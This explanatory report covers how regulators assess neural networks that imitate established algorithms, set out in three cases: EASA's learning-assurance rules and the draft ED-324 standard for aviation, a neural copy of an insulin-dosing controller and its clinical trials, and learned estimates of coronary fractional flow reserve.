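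## Europe's proposed rules for machine learning in aviation

The FAA started with individual projects, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules first. Those rules must cover the many applicants who have no older algorithm to compare their network with, so EASA has concentrated on how developers build and test a network, under the name learning assurance. Under the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, developers must find and correct errors in the training process, and the resulting network must meet its requirements and cope with inputs that weren't in its training data.

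EASA has worked out the details in a series of non-binding concept papers. The first, in December 2021, covered Level 1 systems, which assist a person. Issue 02, in March 2024, added Level 2 systems, which cooperate with a person. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, where the person may be far away or absent. These levels measure human involvement and are separate from the design assurance levels A to E, which measure how much harm a failure could do.

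The guidance already has practical effects, because EASA applies it to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for one particular product.

### The W-shaped process

Conventional aircraft development follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down from the requirements to the code, then back up through tests of the code, the equipment and the whole system. Machine learning adds a second V, making a W. *CoDANN II* (2021), a report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, names the stages of the W. The hypothetical examples below concern a network that finds the runway in a camera picture, a task for which nobody has a correct algorithm to copy.

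| Stage | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the learned component | States what the network must achieve, and where | Find the runway from three miles away, in daylight |
| Data management | Collects and labels data, and sets some aside for testing | Keep every picture of certain airports out of training |
| Learning process management | Chooses the type of network, the training method and the measures of success | Count a runway edge more than 1 degree off as a miss |
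| Model training | Fits the weights and compares candidate networks | Train 20 networks and keep the best |
| Learning process verification | Tests the trained model on the data set aside | No misses in 10,000 pictures |
| Model implementation | Converts the model for the aircraft's computer | Store each weight with fewer digits |
| Inference model verification and integration | Tests the converted model on that computer | Still no misses, and every answer arrives in time |
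| Independent data and learning verification | Has someone else review the data and the training | The reviewer notices that no picture shows snow |
| Requirements verification | Checks the component, then the system, against the requirements | Fly approaches with the camera installed |

The first V ends with a trained model, which typically runs on large computers with software that would be unsuitable in an aircraft. The second V produces the inference model, the version that flies. The two can differ slightly. Suppose engineers round each weight to the nearest 0.01, which changes it by at most 0.005. A unit that computes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs of size 1 could then be off by as much as 5, although the rounding errors mostly cancel and the typical error would be about 0.1. Under EASA's guidance, applicants must document such changes and show that the changes don't degrade the model's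 behavior. If the manufacturer later changes the flight hardware, it must work out which evidence to redo.

Engineers can use comparison evidence in this process even when no older system exists, because the trained model serves as the reference for the inference model. The comparison is unusually easy because they can run both models on as many inputs as they like, and tools like the one Xiang and Shao used may be able to bound the difference if the networks are small. But the comparison can't reveal a fault that both models share, such as one caused by training data that included no snow.

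### Error on new inputs

EASA wants applicants to choose suitable performance measures and test the model against them on independent data that reflect real operating conditions. It also wants "quantifiable generalization bounds", meaning limits on how much worse the network will do on new inputs than on the data the developer used. A generalization bound limits the average error, or the share of wrong answers, over inputs drawn from the same source as the data. Unlike the worst-case bounds that engineers compute for controllers, it doesn't limit the error on any single input.

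Statistical learning theory offers bounds that a developer can calculate from the training data alone. The simplest is

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln M + ln 20) / 2n),

with 95% confidence. Here n is the number of independent training examples and M is the number of different networks that training could have produced. M matters because training picks the network that looks best on these examples, and with more candidates, it's more likely that one looks good by luck.

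M is enormous for a neural network. If each weight takes up 32 bits, a network with W weights has 2^(32W) possible versions, and ln M is about 22W. Each of the small collision-avoidance networks had about 11,000 parameters, so with a million training examples the added term would be about 0.35. Under this bound, a network that made no mistakes in training could still be wrong on 35% of new inputs. With a million weights, the term is 3.3, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. More refined bounds use, for example, the size of the weights instead of a simple count. Some give meaningful results, but for large networks they usually stay far above the errors seen in tests. One reason is that a large network can memorize its examples, including mislabeled ones, so a low training error is weak evidence about new inputs.

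Data held out of training avoid this problem because the network is already fixed when the test begins, so M is 1. With a million independent test examples, the added term falls to about 0.0012, however large the network is. If the network makes no errors on them, the 3/n rule gives a tighter limit.

It makes sense to use both kinds of estimate. Before the final test, the developer predicts how much worse the network will do on new data, and the test then checks the prediction. Suppose the developer expects an error rate of 0.2%, the requirement allows 2%, and the test gives 1%. The network passes, so the test alone would raise no concern, but the gap between 0.2% and 1% means the developer has misjudged something about the data or the training and should find out what before relying on the result.

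Applicants also have to show that small disturbances to the input don't cause large changes in the output. Training can also be unstable, meaning that leaving out a few examples produces a noticeably different network. But stability isn't always desirable. The collision-avoidance table changes its advisory abruptly at certain boundaries, and Julian and colleagues found that a network that smoothed over one of these boundaries caused more near-collisions. An applicant who copies a table should show that the network switches advisories where the table does and is stable elsewhere.

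EASA knew that these objectives needed better methods. It managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), with funding from the European Union. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project. According to EASA (2026), it studied practical methods and tools for generalization, for checking that data are complete and representative, and for the robustness of both training algorithms and trained models.

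### Why the first rules stop at level C

EASA will at first accept only learned components at level C or below, and only if they learn offline from labeled examples. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute these limits to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. A developer can't claim a lower level for the network just because it is a small part of a larger system.

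The amount of testing required supports a cutoff around here. Safety assessments of airliners customarily allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a hazardous one about once in 10 million. Under the 3/n rule, demonstrating those rates for a network would require 300,000 failure-free hours at level C and 30 million at level B. A hundred computers simulating flights in real time would take about four months to reach the first total and 34 years to reach the second. Faster simulation would help only if it were realistic enough to include the rare conditions that cause failures.

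The cap is cruder than that reasoning, though, because it ignores how simple the network is. It makes no exception for a network with a few well-defined numerical inputs, which Cofer suggests might be acceptable even at level A. A blanket limit does spare the regulator from arguing with every applicant over whether their network is simple enough, which is somewhat useful while nobody has much experience.

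EASA may be preparing to loosen its assurance requirements in one respect. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes a "net safety benefit" provision. If a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, an EASA board could allow it an assurance level one step lower than its failures would normally require, unless those failures would be of the most catastrophic kind.

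This could help a learned approximation that outperforms its reference, as the first collision-avoidance network did in simulation. It would also be risky for such an approximation, because the benefit is an average over many encounters, and a lower assurance level means less searching for the rare encounters in which the new system causes harm. Bak and Tran found such encounters only by looking for them.

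### The joint standard, still a draft

Applicants need more detail than the concept papers provide. A joint committee, created in 2019 by EUROCAE and the engineering body SAE International, is writing a document to supply it, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The document would leave the existing software and hardware standards unchanged and add a layer above them for the "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models and the processing of their inputs and outputs.

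SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the scope of the standard's first issue, which covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems. It allows only models that are trained by supervised learning and stop learning before they enter service. Developers must still begin with a conventional hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if the result is level A or B, or the air traffic equivalent. The first issue excludes human factors and information security. A second issue is to add techniques such as reinforcement learning.

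According to one slide, a deployed model is software and is "either correct and qualified", possibly with known problems on record, or incorrect and not qualified. On the same slide, safety in machine learning is a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors. These claims are consistent only if "correct" means that the network's error rate is within an agreed limit. For a network that copies a table, a developer could use a stricter definition that requires every answer to be right.

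The standard is running late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of December 31. The worked use cases and other supporting reports were due in June 2027. Until the committee publishes a final version, an applicant who follows the draft may have to redo some of the work.

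Regulators would still have to recognize the standard after its publication, as they did with DO-178C. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's main concern was whether the standard would arrive in time to support the new European regulations, while the FAA's was the standard's emphasis on development.

### From guidance to regulation

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI in Chapter III, Section 2, including data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Most of these apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules on AI must take them into account. The Act gives no number for "appropriate" accuracy, so EASA is left to decide what it means for a flight function.

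EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on November 10, 2025. It proposes detailed specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the proposal includes both supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabeled data. That is broader than the first issue of ED-324, so some applicants could have to meet the European specifications without a joint standard that explains how.

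These specifications are generic. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to build them into the regulations for each area of aviation. The second proposal matters more to manufacturers than the first because it would connect the specifications to the rules for getting approval.

Public comment on the first proposal closed in March 2026. As of September 10, EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second proposal (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Applicants in the autumn of 2026 therefore still relied on concept papers and project-specific conditions, much as FAA applicants relied on issue papers, even though the two agencies had started from opposite positions.

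### What a good process can and can't establish

The case for judging the process is strongest for systems like the runway camera, which have no table to check against. Someone has to ask whether the data included snow, because testing on more pictures from the same collection won't reveal that snow is missing.

Interpreting the test results also requires records of the development process. The tight limit from held-out data assumes that M is 1. If the developer tests ten finished networks on the same million examples and keeps the best, M is 10 and the added term rises only from 0.0012 to 0.0016. But if the developer repeatedly adjusts the network in response to the results and retests it on the same data, the network gradually adapts to that data and the calculation no longer holds. Two identical networks with identical test scores can therefore deserve different levels of trust, depending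 on how often their developers used the test results to make adjustments.

Good records also help with repairs. Julian and colleagues could trace one fault in their 45 networks to a penalty they had used in training, which would have been much harder with only the finished weights.

None of this limits the errors that remain. Suppose the developer of the runway network completes every stage properly and the network finds the runway in all 10,000 test pictures. The tester can then be 95% confident that it misses the runway in no more than about 0.03% of pictures. At ten pictures a second, a two-minute approach has 1,200 pictures, so the result is consistent with an average of 0.36 misses per approach. Software that compares successive pictures can probably ignore scattered misses. But if the misses cluster, most approaches will have none and a few will have a long run of them, and the pilot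 may lose guidance at a bad moment. The process can reveal whether misses cluster only if its requirements are about whole approaches and its tests include enough of them.

The test figure also applies only to airports and weather like those in the data. EASA proposes to address this by stating the operating conditions precisely, monitoring the system in service and adding other safeguards where nobody can fully explain the model. These measures are sensible and limit the consequences of errors, but the regulator still has to judge how often errors will occur.

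### Whether an exact reference makes approval easier

Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, argues that the older standards fall short because development has shifted from starting with requirements to starting with data. A network that copies a finite table only partly makes that shift, because the table supplies a requirement for every input.

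Several of EASA's objectives then become almost trivial to meet. The data are complete because they include every grid point, and the labels are correct by definition. If the system rounds each input to a grid point, as the DLR hybrid does, it meets the generalization objective by construction because it never sees a new input. The training also needs little scrutiny. EASA expects developers to qualify their training software only if they claim certification credit for it, and developers who have checked every answer don't need that credit.

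EASA applies similar reasoning to tools that aviation companies use on the ground. In its 2026 account of its approach, EASA accepts that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but requires qualification if people rely on that output unchecked. The same principle would justify a less demanding approval process for a network that engineers have fully checked against a table.

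But EASA scales its requirements by how much harm a failure could do and how much a person is involved, and neither depends on whether a reference exists. The applicant still has to verify the inference model on the flight computer, control its configuration and address the human factors. The cap also still applies. If a collision-avoidance function were at level B, the early guidance would exclude a network that had matched the table at every grid point, just as it would exclude one that finds runways in pictures.

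The older rules, in DO-178C, are more permissive on this point. They let an applicant propose exhaustive input testing in place of some other verification activities, if the software is simple and isolated enough for its inputs to be bounded. A developer could present the hybrid as a compressed table that uses multiplication, and seek approval for it at any level. No regulator appears to have accepted this argument, and EASA could reply that a trained network is machine learning however its developer describes it.

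The decision diagrams of Boniol and colleagues avoid the dispute because they involve no training, so the rules for machine learning don't apply to them. If an exact copy that uses no neural network is small enough to fit, the European proposals give manufacturers another reason to prefer it.

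## An insulin-dosing algorithm copied into a neural network

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. An automated insulin delivery system, often called an artificial pancreas, links the pump to a glucose sensor and uses an algorithm to set the dose every few minutes, aimed at keeping glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* explains that most commercial systems are hybrids, so users still have to tell the pump when they eat.

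Insulin injected under the skin starts working slowly and continues for hours, so an algorithm that reacts only to the current glucose reading always responds too late. Model predictive control, the method behind the chemical-reactor controllers, can allow for the delay because it plans ahead. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (Castillo, Pryor and colleagues, 2025) describes the University of Virginia's version. Every five minutes, it estimates how much insulin has yet to reach the blood, predicts glucose, and searches for doses that bring it towards 120 mg/dL. The search penalizes predicted glucose below 70 mg/dL but doesn't rule it out.

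### Why copy the algorithm

The search is hard to run on a small wearable device. Castillo and colleagues estimate that a common type of solver needs at least 110 kilobytes of working memory, and its number of steps varies from one dose to the next. Their neural network takes 41 kilobytes of storage, needs about 1 kilobyte of working memory, and always does the same 36 or so small matrix multiplications.

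Speed is a weaker reason for using the network. In the first trial, the original took 8.3 milliseconds per dose and the network took 1.4, but a pump has five minutes between doses. Even a chip a thousand times slower could run the original in about eight seconds. Memory and battery life matter more. A developer could instead run the original on a phone, but dosing would then depend on the phone being charged and nearby.

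The original algorithm is already an approximation in one sense, because its solver stops when it is close enough to the ideal dose. Castillo and colleagues, who built the network, say that regulators accept solvers largely because mathematicians have proved that the remaining error is below a stated tolerance. They say neural networks need similar proofs, which is an argument for a worst-case bound.

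So far, the researchers offer better training data. They ran the original algorithm on 100 virtual patients for a total of 4.5 million simulated days, which produced about 1.3 billion pairs of a patient's state and the right dose. They then discarded near-duplicates, keeping more examples where a small change in the patient's state changes the dose sharply. Training on the filtered data made the network about four times as accurate.

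To see how much information the filtering lost, the researchers compared the dose at each state with the dose at the nearest state they had kept. With evenly spaced examples, the average difference was 1.78 thousandths of a unit per minute, but the largest was 298.76, or about 1.5 units over five minutes. Keeping more examples in the sensitive regions reduced the largest difference to 3.26. These figures measure gaps in the data that the network has to fill, not the network's errors.

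The researchers concluded that they had enough data because new simulations added little. That is true at the coarsest setting, where only 2% of the last new states were unlike any they had kept, but at the finest setting 24% were.

### The University of Virginia trial

Boris Kovatchev's team at the university tested the network, which they called the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas, on 15 adults who already used automated insulin delivery. Each participant spent two consecutive 20-hour sessions in a hotel, one with the network and one with the original algorithm, in random order. In this crossover design, each person serves as their own comparison. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

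| | Neural network | Original algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 86.08% | 87.25% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.88% | 1.79% |
| Average glucose | 130.0 mg/dL | 132.3 mg/dL |
| Computing time per dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

Time in range differed by about 14 minutes per session, and time below 70 differed by about one minute. Neither algorithm caused a serious adverse event.

Glucose also depends on what people eat and how much they move, so comparing glucose between sessions is not a reliable measure of how closely the algorithms agree. The researchers therefore ran both algorithms in the background on identical inputs. The absolute difference between the recommended doses averaged 0.031 units per hour, which is small because many adults need about one unit of background insulin per hour.

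Kovatchev's team presented the trial as a new regulatory and clinical paradigm, and concluded that regulators were open to modern machine learning in insulin delivery. The idea is to start with an algorithm that people understand, copy it into a network, and show that the copy behaves the same way, so that a regulator doesn't have to evaluate a network that learned dosing from scratch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the researchers test two such networks on people under an investigational device exemption.

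That exemption permits a clinical study but not sales, and the FDA can accept more uncertainty when staff are watching 15 adults in a hotel. The reference system was also less established than the word "paradigm" suggests. University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) calls it an advanced experimental system, separate from the university's earlier algorithm, which patients already use in Control-IQ. Even a perfect copy would therefore have been experimental too.

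### What the average leaves out

Over the 300 hours that participants spent on the network, an average difference of 0.031 units per hour adds up to 9.3 units. That total would be harmless if spread over all 3,600 doses, but could kill someone if concentrated in a few. There is no evidence that the network made such concentrated errors, but a regulator would need to know the maximum difference to rule them out.

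The developers could find the network's largest error on the simulated states, because they already have the original's answer for all 1.3 billion of them. At 1.4 milliseconds per state, one processor could run the network on all of them in about three weeks, and a hundred could do it in five hours. The regulator could then ask for the largest excess dose and the state of the virtual patient who would have received it. This wouldn't be a proof, since real patients can reach states that the simulator never produced.

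A verifier might be able to prove some properties of the network, such as that it never recommends more than a certain dose when glucose is low and falling. The network has eight inputs and 384 ReLUs, not many more than the 300 in each of the collision-avoidance networks. Bounding its difference from the original algorithm on every input is much harder because the original is a search procedure rather than a second network. Alsmeier and colleagues needed 6.4 million points for a controller with four inputs, and eight inputs would take roughly 10¹⁴ at a similar density.

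The clinical results are even weaker evidence about rare harm. A severe low is one that the person needs help to treat. By the 3/n rule, 300 hours without one are compatible with a rate as high as one every 100 hours, or nearly 90 a year. Rodrigues and colleagues also note that the trial was too small to establish formally that the network was no worse than the original algorithm.

Innolitics (2025) summarizes the evidence behind an FDA clearance for dosing software from the pump manufacturer Tandem Diabetes Care. In the trial, 215 adults with type 2 diabetes used the automated system for 13 weeks, and one had an episode of severe low blood sugar. Their combined use was about 54 years, roughly 1,600 times as much as the network had.

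### AIDANET, a smaller network with a different comparison

The university's next system, AIDANET, is designed to work without any information about meals. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Pryor et al., 2025) reports a test on six adults, who spent seven days with AIDANET and seven with their usual care. On two of the AIDANET days, participants gave the system some information about meals so that the researchers could try other ways of using AIDANET.

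Participants spent 66.4% of the time in range with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual care. They spent 1.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL with AIDANET (about 23 minutes a day) and 0.9% with usual care (about 13 minutes). With six participants, either difference could be due to chance.

Usual care meant the participants' own commercial hybrid systems, which use different algorithms. These results therefore compare two complete treatments, and would be much the same if AIDANET had used the original algorithm instead of a network. They don't measure how well the network copies that algorithm.

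The evidence that the network matches the original algorithm comes from a separate, retrospective analysis. Rodrigues and colleagues report that the network's small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the original's in 99% of cases, and never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. They also report that the network takes up about 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version.

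An error of 0.0317 units is tiny. If one unit lowers someone's glucose by 50 mg/dL, which is typical for an adult, the error changes it by about 1.6 mg/dL. But with a dose every five minutes, the 1% of doses with larger errors comes to about three a day, and the 99th percentile doesn't limit how large those errors can be.

Agreement below 70 is reassuring but fairly easy to achieve, because a sensible algorithm gives little or no insulin at that point. The insulin that causes a low usually enters the body an hour or two earlier, while glucose is still normal. A more informative figure would be the largest excess dose when glucose was between about 70 and 150 and falling.

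"The original" may itself have been a neural network, since a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah describes the pilot as testing "a new smaller network version". If so, the small network is a copy of a copy, and it could differ from the underlying algorithm by as much as the sum of both copying errors.

### Later trials and the route to approval

*AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop* (Forlenza, Moscoso-Vasquez and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of AIDANET on 34 adults and adolescents, for five days in a hotel and seven at home. Their average glucose was 163.8 mg/dL, compared with 177.9 on their usual hybrid systems, and time spent with low glucose was not meaningfully worse. They went from four mealtime doses a day to none. This is much better clinical evidence than the six-person pilot, but it covers only 408 days of use in total across participants.

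Two more trials follow the same pattern. PlainTrial's *AIDANET At Home Study* lists a 40-person trial that began in September 2025 and compares AIDANET with and without information about meals. A 50-person trial, *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, was planned to start in April 2026 and compares three systems: AIDANET, a version of AIDANET with an added AI component for mealtime doses, and a hybrid system.

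None of these later studies is designed to compare the network with the algorithm it imitates. The researchers are gathering behavioral evidence instead, which makes sense if AIDANET is better than existing treatment. But the case for AIDANET then depends less and less on how faithfully it copies the algorithm, so it needs correspondingly more direct evidence.

No one appears to have publicly applied to sell either network in the United States. Tandem is a collaborating sponsor of the at-home trial, according to DecenTrialz's *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial of AIDANET, an Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm*. MedTech Dive reported that Tandem planned to start a pivotal trial of a fully closed-loop system in 2026 and file with the FDA in 2027. That system may or may not contain a neural network.

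### Too much insulin and too little

Suppose someone has a glucose level of 100 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers it by 50. If the network gives one unit too little, their glucose eventually rises to about 150, which is still in the target range. If it gives one unit too much, their glucose falls to about 50, which is low enough to cause confusion. A larger overdose can cause a seizure, unconsciousness or death. Too little insulin is also dangerous, but usually only when the shortage lasts for hours.

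The pump can also correct an underdose more fully than an overdose. It can give more insulin after an underdose, but after an overdose it can only stop and wait. Feedback therefore makes a persistent excess smaller but can't remove insulin already delivered. If the network gave 31.7 thousandths of a unit too much in every dose for two hours, the total excess would be 0.76 units, enough to lower this person's glucose by about 38 mg/dL. Each of those errors would fall within the range that covers 99% of AIDANET's doses.

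A single bound on the size of the error treats both directions alike. It would be better to set two limits:

−a ≤ g(x) − f(x) ≤ b,

where g(x) is the network's dose, f(x) is the original's, and b is much smaller than a. The limit on excess insulin should be tightest when glucose is falling or a lot of earlier insulin is still active. There should also be a limit on the total excess over several hours.

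The limits would have to depend on the patient too. In a small child, one unit might lower glucose by 200 mg/dL, so an extra quarter of a unit would lower it as much as a whole extra unit would in the adult. The 15 people in the first trial were all adults.

### Dose limits and low-glucose cut-offs

A developer can put ordinary code between the network and the pump. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues list requirements for learned insulin controllers. The system should stop dosing once it has delivered a maximum amount, suspend insulin if actual or predicted glucose falls below a threshold, and shut down safely if it can't be trusted to control glucose.

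If these rules cap the insulin dose in a few lines of conventional code, the cap holds whatever the network recommends, and engineers can verify that code with existing methods. As long as the cap is low enough to prevent serious harm, the network's accuracy matters to the regulator mainly for how well the treatment works.

That condition is hard to meet. For the adult in the example, a limit of half a unit above background insulin in any two hours would keep an overdose from lowering glucose by more than about 25 mg/dL. But a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate might require six units. In a hybrid system, the user requests that insulin separately, so the automatic part can have a fairly tight limit. A system like AIDANET has to deliver mealtime insulin on its own, so its limit must allow six units, which the network could also deliver after wrongly inferring a meal.

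The original algorithm limits the dose, but the limit is far too high to offer much protection. Castillo and colleagues give a maximum of one unit per minute, or five units in five minutes. The network may exceed even that, because it learns the limit only approximately from examples, whereas the solver searches only among doses within it. Some designs add a final step that moves the network's output to the nearest permitted dose.

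A low-glucose cut-off, by contrast, is reliable but late, because insulin already under the skin keeps working after the pump stops at 70 mg/dL. Stopping the pump when low glucose is predicted is better, but the prediction should come from something other than the dosing network. Otherwise, one mistake could cause the overdose and also prevent the cut-off. Neither protection helps if the glucose sensor reads too high, though the original algorithm would fail in that case too.

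Lists of safety rules can also contain mistakes. One of the requirements from Bagheri and colleagues is that the controller give more insulin while glucose is below target, which is presumably a mistake because it could be dangerous. A developer who compared the network with a trusted algorithm would probably notice such an error, so the comparison is worth doing even when the main argument depends on hard limits.

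### When the network starts to learn

The network in the first trial didn't change while people used it. In *Adding AI Technology to Artificial Pancreas Improves Device Efficiency*, Kovatchev says the main possibility the work opens up is a network that adapts to each person over time. The university also hopes to use data from thousands of users. The grant supporting this work, described in NIH RePORTER's *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)*, aims to adjust treatment using both a person's own glucose history and other people's.

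This makes medical sense because people respond differently to insulin and their needs change. The university has already had some success with a less radical kind of adaptation. The University of Virginia's *UVA’s artificial pancreas uses ‘digital twin’ tech to improve diabetes control* reports that time in range rose from 72% to 77% in a six-month study in which the researchers' technology retuned the system every two weeks.

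How the network adapts determines whether the original algorithm can still serve as a reference. Castillo and colleagues point out that personal settings can be inputs to the network, alongside glucose and recent insulin. If the settings change, an engineer can enter the new ones into both the network and the original algorithm and compare the doses. The network stays the same, so earlier comparisons still apply to any settings they covered.

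If the network's weights change, the developer has to rerun those comparisons, and the results will be hard to interpret because the network is supposed to depart from the original. A dose that is 0.3 units higher could mean that the network has learned that this person needs more insulin, or that it has learned something false from a faulty sensor. The developer can distinguish these cases only by checking the person's later glucose readings, because the original contains no information about what makes this person different.

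A network trained on data from thousands of users is easier to regulate than one trained on data from a single user. The developer can train a new version, freeze it, test it and release it to everyone, and the FDA can approve some planned updates in advance. If every pump trains its own network, each patient has a different version, and a trial of other people's networks is weak evidence about any one patient's.

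As a compromise, the pump could keep the frozen network alongside the learning one, since each takes up 11 kilobytes. Ordinary code could then stop the learned dose from exceeding the frozen network's dose by more than a fixed amount. If the frozen network is within ε of the original and the code allows another Δ, the learned dose can exceed the original's by at most ε + Δ. The code would also need to limit the running total of extra insulin, because an allowance of 0.05 units per dose adds up to more than 14 units a day.

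## A learned substitute for blood-flow simulation, and the US test of equivalence

Cardiologists can measure, inside an artery, the same quantity that a flow simulation estimates from a scan and that a neural network estimates by imitating the simulation. This gives them something close to a right answer for checking both the simulation and the network. The researchers who copied the insulin-dosing algorithm had no such reference, because nobody can look up the correct dose for a patient at a given moment. They could only compare the network with the algorithm or watch patients' glucose afterwards.

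That quantity is fractional flow reserve (FFR), the blood pressure just beyond a narrowing in a coronary artery divided by the pressure before it. To measure it, a physician passes a wire with pressure sensors into the artery and gives adenosine, a drug that increases blood flow. If the pressure is 100 before the narrowing and 76 beyond it, FFR is 0.76. A value of 0.80 or less counts as a significant restriction, which may justify a stent or bypass. *Agreement of Fractional Flow Reserve Estimated by Computed Tomography* (Faulder, Prematunga and colleagues, 2024) describes treatment between 0.75 and 0.80 as controversial, because patients in that range had similar rates of serious cardiac events whether or not they had the procedure.

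Measuring FFR with a wire causes about one death and six strokes per 10,000 procedures. It's also often unnecessary. In one study that Faulder and colleagues cite, only 49% of the narrowings that appeared on a CT scan to block at least half the artery had an FFR of 0.75 or less. A good estimate from the scan alone would spare some patients the procedure.

### How a network learned to imitate the simulation

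The simulation starts with a three-dimensional model of the patient's arteries, which software traces from the CT scan. According to *Emerging quantitative CCTA imaging biomarkers for cardiovascular risk stratification*, the software then estimates how much heart muscle each artery supplies, and uses that to estimate how much blood would flow at rest and under adenosine. Finally, it solves the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, to find the pressure along each artery. *Clinical Applications of Fractional Flow Reserve Derived from Computed Tomography* reports that the calculation has millions of elements and needs a supercomputer. The best-known provider, HeartFlow, runs the simulation on its own servers and sends the results back to the hospital.

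Siemens Healthineers trained a neural network to estimate FFR on an ordinary workstation. Its engineers generated 12,000 artificial sets of coronary arteries and ran a flow model on each. *Diagnostic accuracy of coronary computed tomography angiography-derived fractional flow reserve (CT-FFR)* reports that they trained the network, which has four hidden layers, on 10,000 of these sets and checked it on the other 2,000. The network takes measurements of the artery's shape at each point and estimates the FFR that the flow model would calculate there.

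Artificial arteries are easy to generate, and the flow model labels every one of them. But the training uses no pressures measured in patients, so the network can only learn what the flow model already contains. Because the flow model was a simplified ("reduced-order") version of the full equations, the network copies an approximation, much as AIDANET may have. The network also remained a research tool. *Incremental diagnostic value of coronary computed tomography angiography derived fractional flow reserve*, a study from April 2025, lists it as not commercially available.

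### A correlation of 0.997 and an accuracy of 78%

The MACHINE consortium ran both versions on scans from 351 patients at five centers in Europe, Asia and the United States. Physicians had measured FFR with a wire in 525 of these patients' arteries. *Artificial Intelligence Advancements in the Cardiovascular Imaging of Coronary Atherosclerosis* describes this as the first study to compare the learned version with the simulation.

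The network's results had a correlation of 0.997 with the simulation's. When checked against the wire measurements, each had an area under the curve of 0.84, which is the chance that a randomly chosen restricted artery gets a worse score than a randomly chosen unrestricted one. Physicians who judged the scans by eye scored 0.69. The network classified 78% of arteries correctly, compared with 58% by eye. It was still wrong about roughly 115 of the 525 arteries, and because its results were so close to the simulation's, the simulation must have been wrong about most of the same ones.

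A regulator who saw only the first comparison would conclude that the network was nearly perfect.

The correlation doesn't even show that the network's values match the simulation's. A network that always gave a value 0.05 higher than the simulation would have a correlation of exactly 1. It would also have the same area under the curve, because adding a constant doesn't change the order of the scores. But it would move every artery that the simulation put between 0.75 and 0.80 to the other side of the cutoff. To rule this out, an applicant should report the average and largest differences between the network's values and the simulation's.

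Other studies broadly agree with MACHINE. In the same review, Tesche and colleagues found an area under the curve of 0.89 for both versions, and the network correctly identified 79% of the restricted arteries (its sensitivity) and 94% of the unrestricted ones (its specificity). However, *Machine learning and computational fluid dynamics derived FFRCT demonstrate comparable diagnostic performance* (2025), which pooled 23 studies of simulations and 18 of learned versions, found similar specificity but significantly lower sensitivity for the learned versions, meaning they missed a larger share of restricted arteries.

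That analysis compared different groups of patients, and probably different learned products, so the gap may have nothing to do with copying. A constant upward shift would lower sensitivity, but it should also raise specificity, and the analysis found no clear difference in specificity. MACHINE is better evidence of how closely one particular copy matches the original, because it tested both versions on the same arteries.

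### An example near the cutoff

Suppose an artery has a true FFR of 0.76, with a pressure of 100 before the narrowing and 76 beyond it. The scan is slightly blurred, and the software traces the narrowing 10% too wide. For smooth flow through a tube, resistance is proportional to 1/r⁴, where r is the radius. The calculated resistance is therefore 1/1.1⁴, or about 68%, of the true value. At the same flow, the calculated pressure drop is about 16 instead of 24, so the simulation gives an FFR of 0.84.

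If a worst-case bound guarantees that the network stays within 0.01 of the simulation's value of 0.84, the network will give a value between 0.83 and 0.85, and the physician will still get the wrong answer even though the guarantee holds.

Here is that artery beside two others, with made-up values:

| Artery | Wire | Simulation | Network | Result at the 0.80 cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 | Both miss the restriction |
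| B | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 | The simulation misses it and the network detects it |
| C | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | The simulation is right and the network raises a false alarm |

The simulation and the network each give the same value for artery B as for artery C, so comparing only those two columns would suggest two equally bad disagreements. Only the wire measurement shows that the network improves on the simulation in one artery and makes a new error in the other.

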